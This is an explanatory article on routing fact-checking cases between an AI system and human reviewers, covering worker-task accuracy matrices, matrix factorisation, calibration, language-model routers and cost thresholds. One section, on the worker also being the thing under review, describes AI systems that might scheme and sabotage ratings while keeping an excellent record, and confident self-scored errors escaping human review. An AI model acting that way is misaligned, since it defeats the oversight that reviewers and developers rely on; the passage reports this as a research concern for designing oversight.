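# Routing cases between an AI system and human reviewers by predicted reliability

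## What it means to route cases between an AI system and people

Routing between an AI system and people means deciding, for each item that needs a judgement, whether the AI system or a human reviewer handles it. Each item is called a case, and the rule or model that decides is called a router. Organisations need a router when an AI system can do most of a job and people have time for only part of it. Content moderation on large websites is a common example. A model usually catches the plainly prohibited posts, and the ambiguous ones go to a person who can apply cultural context and common sense (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*).

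Fact-checking is another example. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared how accurately people and an AI system could fact-check 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written in reply to users. Raters recruited online checked about 25 sentences an hour. The AI fact-checker, which the researchers built, searches the web, selects evidence and gives a verdict. Judged against labels from high-quality human raters, it was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% on average for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among several raters.

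Suppose a company's chatbot writes 10,000 checkable sentences a day, and the company employs ten reviewers who each work six hours. If each reviewer checks 25 sentences an hour, together they can check 1,500 sentences once each. The AI fact-checker alone judges the other 8,500. If the company picked the 1,500 at random and used the reviewers' verdicts for them, accuracy would probably fall, because a single reviewer is right less often than the AI fact-checker. The reviewers help only if the router sends them sentences on which they are more likely than the AI to be right, and it has to pick those sentences before anyone knows the right answer.

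### Crowd work and assignment by past accuracy

Crowdsourcing researchers faced a version of this problem when all the workers were people. Crowd work splits a large job into small pieces and pays many people over the internet to do them. The best-known marketplace, Amazon Mechanical Turk, opened in 2005. Amazon first used the system in its own operations, according to IEEE Spectrum, then sold it as a service to other businesses, which posted jobs such as transcribing audio or captioning images. Amazon shut it permanently on 30 September 2026, according to the notice quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

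Workers on these platforms mostly chose their own tasks. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) likens the arrangement to a first-come, first-served market. A requester posts a job with a price and perhaps some eligibility rules, and anyone who qualifies can start. The workers were contractors and could turn down any job. Choice can improve quality. *Crowdsourced Task Routing via Matrix Factorization* (Jung and Lease, 2013) cites an experiment on an in-house platform in which people did better work on tasks they had picked than on tasks they were assigned arbitrarily. But choice only helps if workers can find the jobs that suit them, and Mechanical Turk's search tools were so limited that workers' picks were often closer to random than one might expect.

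Alternatively, the platform or the requester can use each worker's accuracy on past tasks to send new work to the people who will probably do it best. Finding the best assignment is computationally hard even in simple versions of the problem, so researchers use approximations. In *Parallel Task Routing for Crowdsourcing* (2014), an approximate routing algorithm tested on live workers from the freelance site oDesk used only 48% of the labour that the common round-robin strategy used.

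Hettiachchi and colleagues distinguish two levels of matching. A platform can decide which kind of task suits a worker, such as classifying images or judging the mood of a text, or which individual questions within a task to give that worker. The fact-checking company has the same two levels. Its cases are single sentences, and a task type is a group of cases that it treats as alike when it records accuracy, such as all sentences that contain a date or a figure, or all medical claims.

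### The worker-task matrix

A record of past accuracy fits naturally into a table, the worker-task matrix. Each row is a worker, each column is a task type, and each cell holds the share of such cases that the worker got right. Jung and Lease's rows were all people, but nothing stops the company from giving its AI system a row as well. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| | Dates and figures | Medical claims | Quotations |
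|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Ben | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| Chloe | 88% | not measured | 84% |
| AI system | 95% | 75% | 60% |

Based on the table, dates and figures should go to the AI system and quotations to Ana. Medical claims are less clear, because nobody has tested Chloe on them. Her scores on the other two columns are very close to Ana's, and Ana drops to 70% on medical claims, so Chloe would probably score about 70% too. That is a better guess than her 86% average on the other two columns, which would make her the best person for medical claims. Medical claims should therefore go to Ben.

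That inference is an example of collaborative filtering, which predicts a missing entry from rows and columns with similar patterns. Film recommenders use it to predict a viewer's rating of an unseen film from the ratings of viewers with similar taste. Jung and Lease replaced ratings with accuracies. Their method uses the scores to infer which tasks are similar, so it needs no description of the tasks' content. Four rows would be far too few to rely on, and a real matrix has many more gaps.

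### Three ways to predict reliability

The matrix shows accuracy by task type, so every case in a column gets the same prediction. If the AI system is right on 75% of medical claims, every medical claim gets 75%, whether it concerns the common cold or a rare drug interaction. This is crude, but the company can look up the number before the AI system produces an answer, and it has a comparable number for each reviewer.

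The AI system's confidence on each case is a finer signal. Some systems can output a percentage when prompted. Confidence can also be measured by running the system repeatedly on the same question and counting how often the answers agree. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted answers, and used the share of the rest that matched the majority verdict as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or lower, the AI fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Those sentences make up about 15% of the set, the same share that the company's ten reviewers can read. A majority vote takes several readings per sentence, which is more than its reviewers can manage, but in a later round of the study, single unassisted ratings were still right on 69.3% of the low-confidence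 sentences.

An AI system's confidence concerns only its own answer, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would do better. A sentence that is hard for the AI system may also be hard for the reviewer, in which case handing it over gains nothing. Learning to defer tries to solve this problem by training a model to decide, case by case, when to answer and when to hand over to a person. The training data include the person's answers as well as the correct ones, so the model can learn when the person is more likely to be right. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, object that existing methods need large training sets labelled by every expert, and costly retraining when the group of experts changes. Adding a reviewer to a worker-task matrix is easier, because it takes one extra row with mostly empty cells.

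A router assigns each case to either the AI system or a person, but the two can also work together on a case. Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish this delegation from assistance, where the person decides after seeing the AI system's output, and combination, where a formula merges the two answers. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) object in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that learning to defer uses only the expert's prediction. A reviewer who knows why a medical claim is wrong, for example, could give the system that explanation as well as the label "inaccurate".

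### Calibration and discrimination

One mark of a good confidence score is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If the AI system attaches 80% confidence to 100 sentences and is right on 80 of them, it is calibrated at that level. If it is right on only 60, it is overconfident.

Calibration always holds over some grouping of cases, a point that Nalisnick and colleagues build into their definition. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the group that contains case $x$, and $f_y(x)$ for the confidence that the predictor gives to answer $y$. The predictor is calibrated for that grouping when

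$$f_y(x) = P(y \mid \Phi(x)),$$

that is, when its confidence in an answer equals the average probability of that answer across the group. With very fine groups this is a demanding standard, and with one big group it is nearly empty. The worker-task matrix sits in between. A score of 75% on medical claims may be exactly right for medical claims as a whole and still hide 95% on drug names and 55% on dosages.

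Discrimination is the ability of a score to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, if an AI system gives three right answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers with confidence 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

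A system can be well calibrated without ranking its cases well, and vice versa. An AI system that is right 88% of the time and reports 88% for every sentence is well calibrated overall, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its scores don't help the company choose which 1,500 sentences to send for review. Halving every confidence score would ruin calibration but leave the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. Only the ranking matters for filling a fixed number of review slots. Calibration starts to matter when the router compares the AI system with a reviewer, because estimates of 75% for the AI system and 80% for Ben are a reason to choose Ben only if both match actual accuracy.

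Ranking cases by predicted reliability often works only moderately well in oversight tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safety-related judgements such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. Rescaling the scores reduced the overall calibration error but did not necessarily help identify more errors.

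### What the crowd method takes for granted

Crowd routing grew up in particular conditions, and an organisation that borrows the method borrows four assumptions with it.

One is that there are many workers whose errors are independent. A crowd platform can have hundreds of people on a job, so there are many people's answers to compare, and the workers are unlikely to all share the same blind spot. The fact-checking company has ten reviewers and perhaps two or three AI systems. Adding more models may not help much, because Shi and colleagues found that the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's errors.

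The method also depends on accuracy transferring between similar tasks. Jung and Lease assumed that it does, and their Mechanical Turk data gave some support for this, at least among the better workers. It is less obvious that accuracy transfers this way for an AI system. Jain and colleagues call current AI "jagged", meaning that a system can beat people across a domain and then do unexpectedly badly on particular problems within it. A person who can check the date of a battle can usually check the date of a treaty, but the company would have to measure whether a language model is similarly accurate on two task types that look alike to a person.

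Past accuracy predicts future accuracy only if the worker, human or AI, stays much the same. Reviewers change as they learn and tire, and Jung and Lease left changes through fatigue or training as an open question. An AI system can change overnight if its developer replaces the model.

The last assumption, that accuracy under test equals accuracy in use, is perhaps the easiest to break without noticing. Platforms often measure workers by slipping in questions with known answers, and Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that workers may jointly identify these questions when a large batch contains only a few, and take more care over them. Jung and Lease used records from people who had chosen their own tasks, and acknowledged that accuracy could drop if someone else assigned the tasks. Routing itself can also make accuracy in use differ from accuracy under test. In the fact-checking study, the raters'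 majority vote was right on 80.6% of all sentences, but on 71.3% of those the AI fact-checker was unsure about. A company that measured its reviewers on a random mix of cases and then sent them only the hard ones would therefore overestimate their accuracy.

### When the worker is also the thing under review

In ordinary labelling, workers produce a dataset, and a careless worker spoils some of the labels. In AI oversight, people review an AI system to catch false or harmful behaviour, and developers often use their judgements to train and evaluate that system. Shi and colleagues point out that developers can therefore train raters' mistakes into the system and reward output that merely looks good.

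An AI system may then be both a worker with a row in the matrix and the system whose output needs checking, or a closely related one. If the company uses one model both to write sentences and to check them, the gap in its training data that led to a false sentence can also lead it to approve that sentence. Confidence-based routing makes this worse because the system under review produces the score that determines whether a person looks at a case, so its confident errors may never reach a human reviewer.

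Jain and colleagues add a concern that has no close counterpart in crowd work. Future systems might scheme, meaning that they pursue aims they conceal, and sabotage the ratings they give, so the researchers would not fully trust AI raters without better ways for people to monitor them. They concede that people can sabotage ratings too, but institutions have long practice in guarding against that. The worker-task matrix offers little protection against such sabotage by an AI system. An ordinary bad worker gets low scores, but a system that answered correctly except in the few cases where a false answer served its aims would have an excellent record, and a router that relied on that record would send it more work.

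## Recording past accuracy and predicting the missing entries

To build a worker-task matrix, the fact-checking company chooses its task types, tests each worker on cases whose answers it already knows, and leaves a cell empty where it has no result. It can then estimate the empty cells from the filled ones. This estimation has worked for people under some conditions. Whether it works for an AI system depends largely on how much the cases that are hard for people are also hard for AI.

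### Choosing task types and testing workers

Narrow task types give sharper predictions, because the cases in each column have more in common, but they need more testing. A score of 75% on 20 cases has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the worker's true accuracy could easily be 65% or 85%. On 100 cases, the standard error is about 4 points. Testing ten reviewers on 100 cases in each of five task types takes 5,000 judgements, which is more than three days' work for the whole team at 25 sentences an hour each. Twenty task types would take over thirteen days.

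Crowdsourcing researchers call cases with known answers gold tasks. Each gold task improves the estimate of a worker's accuracy on the task's category but produces no useful work. Kang and Tay (2018) analysed this trade-off in *Task Recommendation in Crowdsourcing Based on Learning Preferences and Reliabilities*. In one of their schemes, the number of gold tasks grows roughly with the square root of the total number of tasks, so a worker who has done four times as many tasks has answered only about twice as many gold ones.

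Tarable, Nordio and colleagues (2014), in *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems*, found that even largely inaccurate estimates of workers' error rates greatly improved the assignment of tasks, at least when the error rates stay fixed. The estimates were less useful for weighing workers' answers against each other afterwards, because the decision rule that relied on them got worse quickly as they became less accurate.

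The company could also use a language model to suggest the task types. Okamoto, Erol and Matlin (2026), in *Trust by Design*, propose having a "critic" model read other models' answers, name the skills that each answer demonstrated or lacked, and group similar names into a short list. The result is a matrix with AI models as rows and skills as columns. The design has no results yet, so it is unclear whether these skills predict accuracy better than task types that a person picks.

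Cells without a result should stay empty. A zero would mean that the worker always gets such cases wrong, and an average would make an untested reviewer look like a tested, average one. Recording the number of cases behind each score also helps, since 80% on ten cases is much weaker evidence than 80% on 500.

### Predicting a missing entry by matrix factorisation

In the invented matrix of reviewers, comparing Chloe with Ana suggested that Chloe would score about 70% on medical claims. Matrix factorisation makes this kind of inference for the whole table at once. It describes each worker and each task type with a short list of numbers, called factors. It predicts a worker's accuracy on a task type by taking the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products.

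Two factors are enough to reproduce the reviewers' rows. Suppose that the lists are:

- Ana (0.9, 0.2) and Ben (0.6, 0.55)
- dates and figures (1, 0), medical claims (0.6, 0.8) and quotations (0.9, 0.2)

Ana's computed accuracy on medical claims is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.70, and Ben's is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.80. Both match the table. Chloe's known scores of 88% and 84% fit only if her list is (0.88, 0.24), so her predicted accuracy on medical claims is 0.88 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.72. The method finds these numbers without labels, though one might interpret the first factor as general care and the second as medical knowledge.

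Jung and Lease used a version called probabilistic matrix factorisation, which had done well in a Netflix contest for predicting film ratings. Write $R_{ij}$ for the measured accuracy of worker $i$ on task type $j$, $W_i$ for the worker's factors and $T_j$ for the task type's factors. The indicator $I_{ij}$ is 1 if the cell is filled and 0 if it is empty. The method looks for the factors that make this quantity as small as possible:

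$$E=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} I_{ij}\,(R_{ij}-W_i\cdot T_j)^2+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\sum_{i}\lVert W_i\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_T}{2}\sum_{j}\lVert T_j\rVert^2$$

The first term sums the squared differences between measured and predicted accuracy. Empty cells contribute nothing because $I_{ij}$ is 0 for them. The other two terms are penalties that grow with the size of the factors, and the constants $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_T$ set their strength.

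On their real data, Jung and Lease used three factors for three tasks. With that many factors, the method could match every filled cell exactly and still put almost any number in the empty ones. The penalties are therefore important because they favour the solution with the smallest factor values, which discourages elaborate patterns that the data don't require.

To find the minimum, the method starts from some initial factors and improves them in small steps, a procedure called gradient descent. For a worker's factors, each step is

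$$W_i \leftarrow W_i+\varepsilon\Big(\sum_j I_{ij}\,(R_{ij}-W_i\cdot T_j)\,T_j-\lambda_W W_i\Big),$$

and the step for a task type has the same form. If the prediction for a cell is too low, the step raises the factors that produced it, while the penalty pulls them slightly back towards zero. Jung and Lease set the step size $\varepsilon$ to 0.005 and both penalties to 0.01. Take a single factor and a single cell, with a worker's factor of 1, a task factor of 0.6 and a measured accuracy of 0.70. The prediction is 0.10 too low, so the worker's factor rises by 0.005 × (0.10 × 0.6 − 0.01 × 1) = 0.00025. The computer repeats such steps until the factors settle, then fills each empty cell with a dot product.

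This formula gives every filled cell the same weight, whether the cell is based on ten cases or a thousand. The company could correct this by multiplying each squared difference by the number of cases in that cell.

### How well it worked for crowd workers

Jung and Lease first tried the method on simulated workers, whose true accuracies they knew. They drew the accuracies from a normal distribution in which a worker who did well on one task tended to do well on others. They measured task similarity by the strength of this correlation. They then turned some workers, mostly weaker ones, into "spammers" with low accuracies picked at random. The matrices ranged from 5 tasks and 500 workers to 30 tasks and 3,000 workers.

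They compared factorisation with two simpler predictions: a worker's average accuracy on the other tasks, and a weighted average in which similar tasks count for more. The averages did as well as factorisation under three conditions:

- **Few tasks:** the matrix had only 5 tasks and 500 workers.
- **Weak similarity:** the correlation between tasks was only 0.1.
- **Sparse data:** only 10% of the cells were filled.

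In these conditions the typical error was about 19 to 23 percentage points. Factorisation became the most accurate method at a correlation of 0.4. Its error fell steeply once about 30% of the cells were filled, and was below 13 points in the best conditions. Spammers added about 5 points to the error but made little difference to the choice of the best workers, because their low scores made them easy to avoid.

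The real data came from three commercial text-processing tasks on Mechanical Turk, which Jung and Lease were not free to describe. After they dropped workers with fewer than ten examples on a task, 443 remained. Average accuracy was 67.6% on the first task, 59.9% on the second and 49.1% on the third. Jung and Lease write that 43% of the cells in the worker-by-task table were filled, but their worker counts for the three tasks (206, 384 and 167) would fill 57%, so 43% may be the share that was empty.

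On this incomplete matrix, factorisation and an older method, singular value decomposition, both had a typical error of 17 points. But the ten workers whom factorisation ranked highest were right 77.3% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the older method's top ten and 38.1% for ten random workers. Two methods with the same overall error can therefore differ greatly in how well they find the best workers, which is what a router needs to do.

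Jung and Lease compared factorisation with the averages using the 54 workers who had completed every example of all three tasks. The table shows the real accuracy of the ten workers each method selected.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | 0.901 | 0.932 | 0.946 | 0.926 |
| Weighted average | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.712 | 0.793 |
| Plain average | 0.825 | 0.821 | 0.712 | 0.786 |
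| Random choice | 0.684 | 0.688 | 0.687 | 0.686 |

Factorisation clearly performed best, and more than half of its lead over the weighted average came from the third task. When Jung and Lease chose only the best worker for each task, however, both averages did about as well as factorisation. A company that wants one specialist per task type may therefore not need factorisation. It becomes useful when the specialist can't handle the whole load and the company also needs the next nine people.

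The result is somewhat surprising, because in the simulations averages were good enough for small matrices. The difference may be because these 54 workers had no gaps in their records, whereas the small simulated matrices were 80% empty. But 54 people and three tasks are not much evidence, and a team of ten reviewers is smaller than anything Jung and Lease tested.

The design also leaves out some of what a company would face. Jung and Lease simulated the assignment afterwards and did not route any actual work. The ten-example rule removed between 57% and 69% of the workers on each task, so the results don't cover people with very short records. All the workers had high approval ratings to begin with. A shorter follow-up, *Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing via Matrix Factorization based Task Routing* (Jung, 2014), still listed a large-scale test on Mechanical Turk as future work.

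### Adding an AI system to the matrix

Suppose that two reviewers and an AI system have these records, again with invented figures:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Reviewer B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| AI system | 0.945 | 0.84 | not measured |

One factor per worker and one per task type are enough to reproduce every filled cell. Reviewer B's accuracy is always 0.8 times reviewer A's, and the AI system's is 1.05 times reviewer A's on both types where the company has tested it. If the task types have factors of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, the workers have factors of 1, 0.8 and 1.05. The prediction for the empty cell is then 1.05 × 0.60 = 0.63, ignoring the small effect of the penalties. This is higher than reviewer A's 0.60, so the router sends type 3 to the AI system.

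Now suppose the AI system's true accuracy on type 3 is 0.35. Out of 1,000 cases, it gets 350 right, while reviewer A would have got 600. If the prediction had been correct, the gain over reviewer A would have been only 30 cases. If these are the only two possibilities, the company should be at least 89% sure of the prediction before using the AI system.

Factorisation used the data it had and came closer than the AI system's plain average of 0.89 would have. Its estimate was still poor because the factor for type 3 comes entirely from people. People find type 3 harder than type 1, and the method assumes that it is harder for the AI system to the same degree. Adding human reviewers would make the factor more precise but wouldn't make this assumption any safer.

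Adding a second factor doesn't solve the problem either. In the earlier table, the AI system scores only 60% on quotations. If the company hadn't measured this, the two factors that fit Ana and Ben perfectly would have predicted 90%.

Factorisation is most useful when testing takes a lot of time and effort, as it does with people. AI rows are easier to fill, because an AI system can answer 20 gold cases in minutes. If the system's true accuracy is 35%, the chance that it gets 12 or more of the 20 right is only about 2%, so even this small test would probably expose the mistake. Most of the effort goes into establishing the right answers, and the company can reuse the same 20 cases for every reviewer and every future model.

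### Whether human difficulty predicts AI difficulty

Researchers have compared how difficult questions are for people and for AI systems, mostly using exam questions and puzzles. They rank the questions by difficulty for people and by difficulty for language models, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relation.

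The correlations between human difficulty and model errors are mostly positive but weak or moderate. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues gave 21 models four sets of exam questions with difficulty scores from real students. The correlation was only 0.13 for US medical licensing questions, and the highest was 0.39, for the maths section of the SAT, a US college admission test. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between models' miss rates on word puzzles and difficulty for 10,000 human solvers per puzzle. For competition maths, *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and the average accuracy of 35 models. This correlation is negative because the models were less accurate on questions that people rated harder.

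The relation also varies a lot from one subject to another. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), models' probabilities of answering correctly correlated with human success rates at 0.32 to 0.56 on an English reading test, but negatively on some history questions for fourth-graders. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues estimated difficulty from thousands of models' answers and compared it with human-based measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were close to zero. The number of steps correlated with AI difficulty at 0.49 on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another.

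These figures probably understate how well a human column predicts an AI cell, because they compare individual questions, which are noisier than averages over a whole task type. Some of the correlations are also low because the questions are too easy for the models. For 76% of the medical questions, over 90% of the models answered correctly, which leaves little variation in difficulty to predict.

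The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because on exam questions a prediction based on people is more likely to underrate the AI system than to overrate it. Over 90% of the models solved 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest. Questions that were easy for people but that most models got wrong made up at most 1.3% of any of the four sets, according to Li and colleagues, so a drop to 0.35 would be unusual. It is less clear that this holds outside exams. Kordi and colleagues mention counting as a task that is easy for people and can be hard for language models, and checking whether a quotation is exact might be another.

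Some researchers measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, describes AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) acknowledges that human time predicts AI success only imperfectly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI rose with human time overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A rater takes about two and a half minutes to check one sentence, so if the same pattern holds for fact-checking, checking time is a poor guide to whether the AI system will get a sentence right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of maths and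 programming puzzles, cautions that the relation also depends on the kind of task and on whose times set the human baseline.

Other AI systems are probably a better guide. Kordi and colleagues tested their difficulty scores on a family of models they had not used to produce the scores, and accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. If the company has to estimate a missing entry in an AI system's row, it should rely mainly on the rows of other AI systems.

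### Routers among language models

Many papers study matrices in which every row is an AI system. Many companies with access to several language models want to send each question to the one most likely to answer it well, often while keeping costs down. The columns can be individual questions, so every new question is a new column. To compare a new question with earlier ones, most routers convert its text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

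Researchers have tried three main ways to predict which model will be right:

- **Nearest neighbour:** find the past questions with the most similar embeddings and choose the model that did best on them.
- **Factorisation:** learn a list of factors for each model, then combine it with the question's embedding.
- **Item response theory:** estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, as exam designers do for students.

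In the simplest form of item response theory, a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

This form is useful for measuring difficulty, but it doesn't help with routing because the model with the highest ability has the best chance on every question, so the router would always choose it. The one-factor example has the same problem. With factors of 1.05, 1 and 0.8, the AI system comes first on every task type. A router needs at least two factors, or two kinds of ability, to send different cases to different workers.

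Simple methods have held up well in comparisons. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) found that a well-tuned nearest-neighbour router matched and often beat more complex ones, including two kinds of factorisation. Li's explanation is that similar questions tend to suit the same models. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later compared 21 routers on five benchmarks. On average, nearest neighbour chose a model that answered correctly 76.95% of the time, compared with 76.38% for a factorisation method called EmbedLLM and 72.37% for a router based on item response theory.

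The best of these routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle router, an imaginary router that always picks a right answer if any model has one, depending on the benchmark. Lu and colleagues argue that routers mostly learn which models are strong on average, and much less about which model will get a particular question right. On four of the benchmarks, questions that only a few models could answer made up at most 16% of the total but accounted for more than half of the gap. Ten times more training data, combined with better text processing, added only 1.24 points on average.

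Better information about the question may improve predictions more than a better formula. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) ran each question through an openly available language model and used that model's internal activity, before it had written any answer, to predict whether other models would be right. For a group of leading models, the average AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.794 for factorisation and 0.789 for nearest neighbour. Item response theory brought no gain that they could distinguish from noise. They could predict one model's errors from another model's activity, which is further evidence that AI systems tend to get similar questions wrong, but this doesn't show that the same signal would predict a human reviewer's errors.

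The most encouraging result for a company with a plain worker-task matrix comes from *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's routers looked up which source a question came from, such as a set of school maths problems, and chose the model with the best record on that source. It was competitive with much more elaborate routers. This method amounts to reading down one column of a worker-task matrix, so it works only if the matrix already has a column for that source.

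### New workers and new task types

Factorisation can't handle a worker with no record. The worker's row has no filled cells, so only the penalty affects the worker's factors, and the best solution sets them all to zero. The predicted accuracy is then zero on every task type, and the router would never send the new reviewer anything. The same happens with a new task type. A simple fix is to subtract the averages first and factorise only what remains, so a new reviewer starts at the team's average for each task type.

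Some platforms can also use information about workers' behaviour. In *TaskRec*, Yuen, King and Leung (2012) designed a factorisation method for platforms where new workers and tasks keep arriving. Crowd workers don't rate tasks, so the method converts their behaviour on the platform into ratings. These ratings help to recommend tasks, but a worker can be keen on medical claims and still be bad at checking them.

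Language-model routers performed poorly on new types of task. Torti and colleagues removed one source of questions at a time from the training data, then tested the routers on that source. They scored each router on answer quality minus a penalty for cost. On a benchmark called RouterBench, nearest neighbour scored 0.6615, no better than always using the single best model, which scored 0.6618. The neighbours were misleading because, on average, 78% of those found for a new question came from one familiar source with a similar topic or format, and that source was rarely the best guide to which model to choose. A router might match a new batch of sports statistics to familiar questions about dates and figures, although the AI system makes quite different mistakes on the sports statistics.

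Torti and colleagues found two partial fixes. One estimates how much a new question resembles each known source and averages the models' records, weighted by that resemblance, which raised the score to 0.7006. This is close to the weighted average that Jung and Lease used as a baseline. The other replaces the ordinary embedding with a language model's internal activity, which raised the nearest-neighbour score to 0.7007. Using both raised the score to 0.7157. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark.

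Moslem and Kelleher (2026) report in their survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, that EmbedLLM needs retraining whenever a model is added, whereas some other routers need only the new model's results on a sample of questions. In *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere*, Lai and Ye (2026) measured how well routers choose models when they have seen only a few results from each. They compared existing methods with their own router, RouteFM, which they had trained in advance on 1.73 million results from other models and questions. The table shows the average quality of the chosen models' answers on one benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1.

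| Results per model | Plain average | Nearest neighbour | Factorisation | RouteFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.606 | 0.607 | 0.602 | 0.619 |
| 16 | 0.634 | 0.627 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| 32 | 0.656 | 0.639 | 0.657 | 0.663 |
| 64 | 0.657 | 0.641 | 0.660 | 0.661 |

With eight results per model, factorisation did slightly worse than picking the model with the best average so far, but it did slightly better with more results. This agrees with Jung and Lease's simulations, in which averages were good enough for sparse data. RouteFM's advantage was largest when data were scarcest, but it depends on a huge collection of earlier results, and no comparable collection seems to exist for human reviewers.

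These small samples most closely resemble a new reviewer's record. At 25 sentences an hour, a reviewer can check eight gold sentences in about 20 minutes and 64 in about two and a half hours. Nobody in these studies routed work to people, so the figures may not carry over exactly. A company with a small team could still reasonably start with plain averages and have each new reviewer spend a morning on gold cases, then try factorisation once its matrix has more rows and fewer gaps.

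## Deciding which cases go to a person

Predicted reliability shows whether the AI system or a human reviewer is more likely to be right about a case. To assign the case, the router also needs estimates of the harm an error would cause and the resources a review would use.

Suppose that every error costs the same amount, $L$, and that a review costs $c$. Write $q$ for the AI system's predicted reliability on a case and $h$ for the reviewer's. If the AI system handles the case, the expected cost is $(1-q)L$. If the reviewer handles it, the expected cost is $(1-h)L+c$. The reviewer is the cheaper choice when

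$$L\,(h-q)>c.$$

The router should send a case to a person when the cost of an error, multiplied by the gap in predicted reliability, exceeds the cost of a review.

If an error costs the fact-checking company 200 dollars and a review costs 6 dollars, a review is worthwhile only when the reviewer is over 3 percentage points more likely than the AI system to be right, because 6/200 = 0.03. In the invented worker-task matrix, Ben is right on 80% of medical claims and the AI system on 75%. Sending Ben a medical claim therefore reduces the expected cost of errors by 200 × 0.05 = 10 dollars, which is more than the 6 dollars the review costs. If an error cost 100 dollars, the reduction would be only 5 dollars, and the AI system should keep the medical claims even though Ben is better at them.

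*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) contains a proof of the same rule. Under this rule, no single confidence threshold suits every kind of case. At the company's prices, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time should get every sentence on which the AI system's predicted reliability is below 87%. For a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 77%. If an error costs only 20 dollars, the threshold for that less accurate reviewer falls to 50%.

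Besides wages, the cost of a review can include the delay to other work that needs the same reviewer, as in *Queue & AI* (2026).

### Why the task type is too coarse

A single score for a whole task type can hide the cases where a person would help most. Suppose that a task type looks like this:

| | Share of cases | AI system | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 80% | 98% | 85% |
| Hard cases | 20% | 58% | 85% |
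| Whole type | 100% | 90% | 85% |

A router that sees only the bottom row sends nothing to people, because the AI system is more accurate on average. A router that can recognise the hard cases sends those to reviewers and leaves the rest with the AI system. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 85% = 95.4%. For 1,000 cases, with errors at 200 dollars and reviews at 6 dollars, the results are:

| Who handles the cases | Accuracy | Errors | Reviews | Total cost in dollars |
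|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, all cases | 90% | 100 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Reviewers, all cases | 85% | 150 | 1,000 | 36,000 |
| Reviewers on hard cases only | 95.4% | 46 | 200 | 10,400 |

The case-level router almost halves the cost in this example, but a real router won't recognise hard cases perfectly. If only 120 of the 200 cases it sends are hard, accuracy is 92.2% and the saving falls from 9,600 to 3,200 dollars. Reviewers may also do worse on the hard cases, as raters did in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study. If they are right on only 71% of them, accuracy is 92.6% and the saving is 4,000 dollars. At 61%, the reviews save only about as much as they cost.

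Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, found a similar pattern in photographs of the back of the eye used to detect diabetic eye disease. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's about 4%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs and far more than its average on a small set. Dividing the photographs between the algorithm and the doctors reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, lower than giving them all to the algorithm, which the averages alone would favor.

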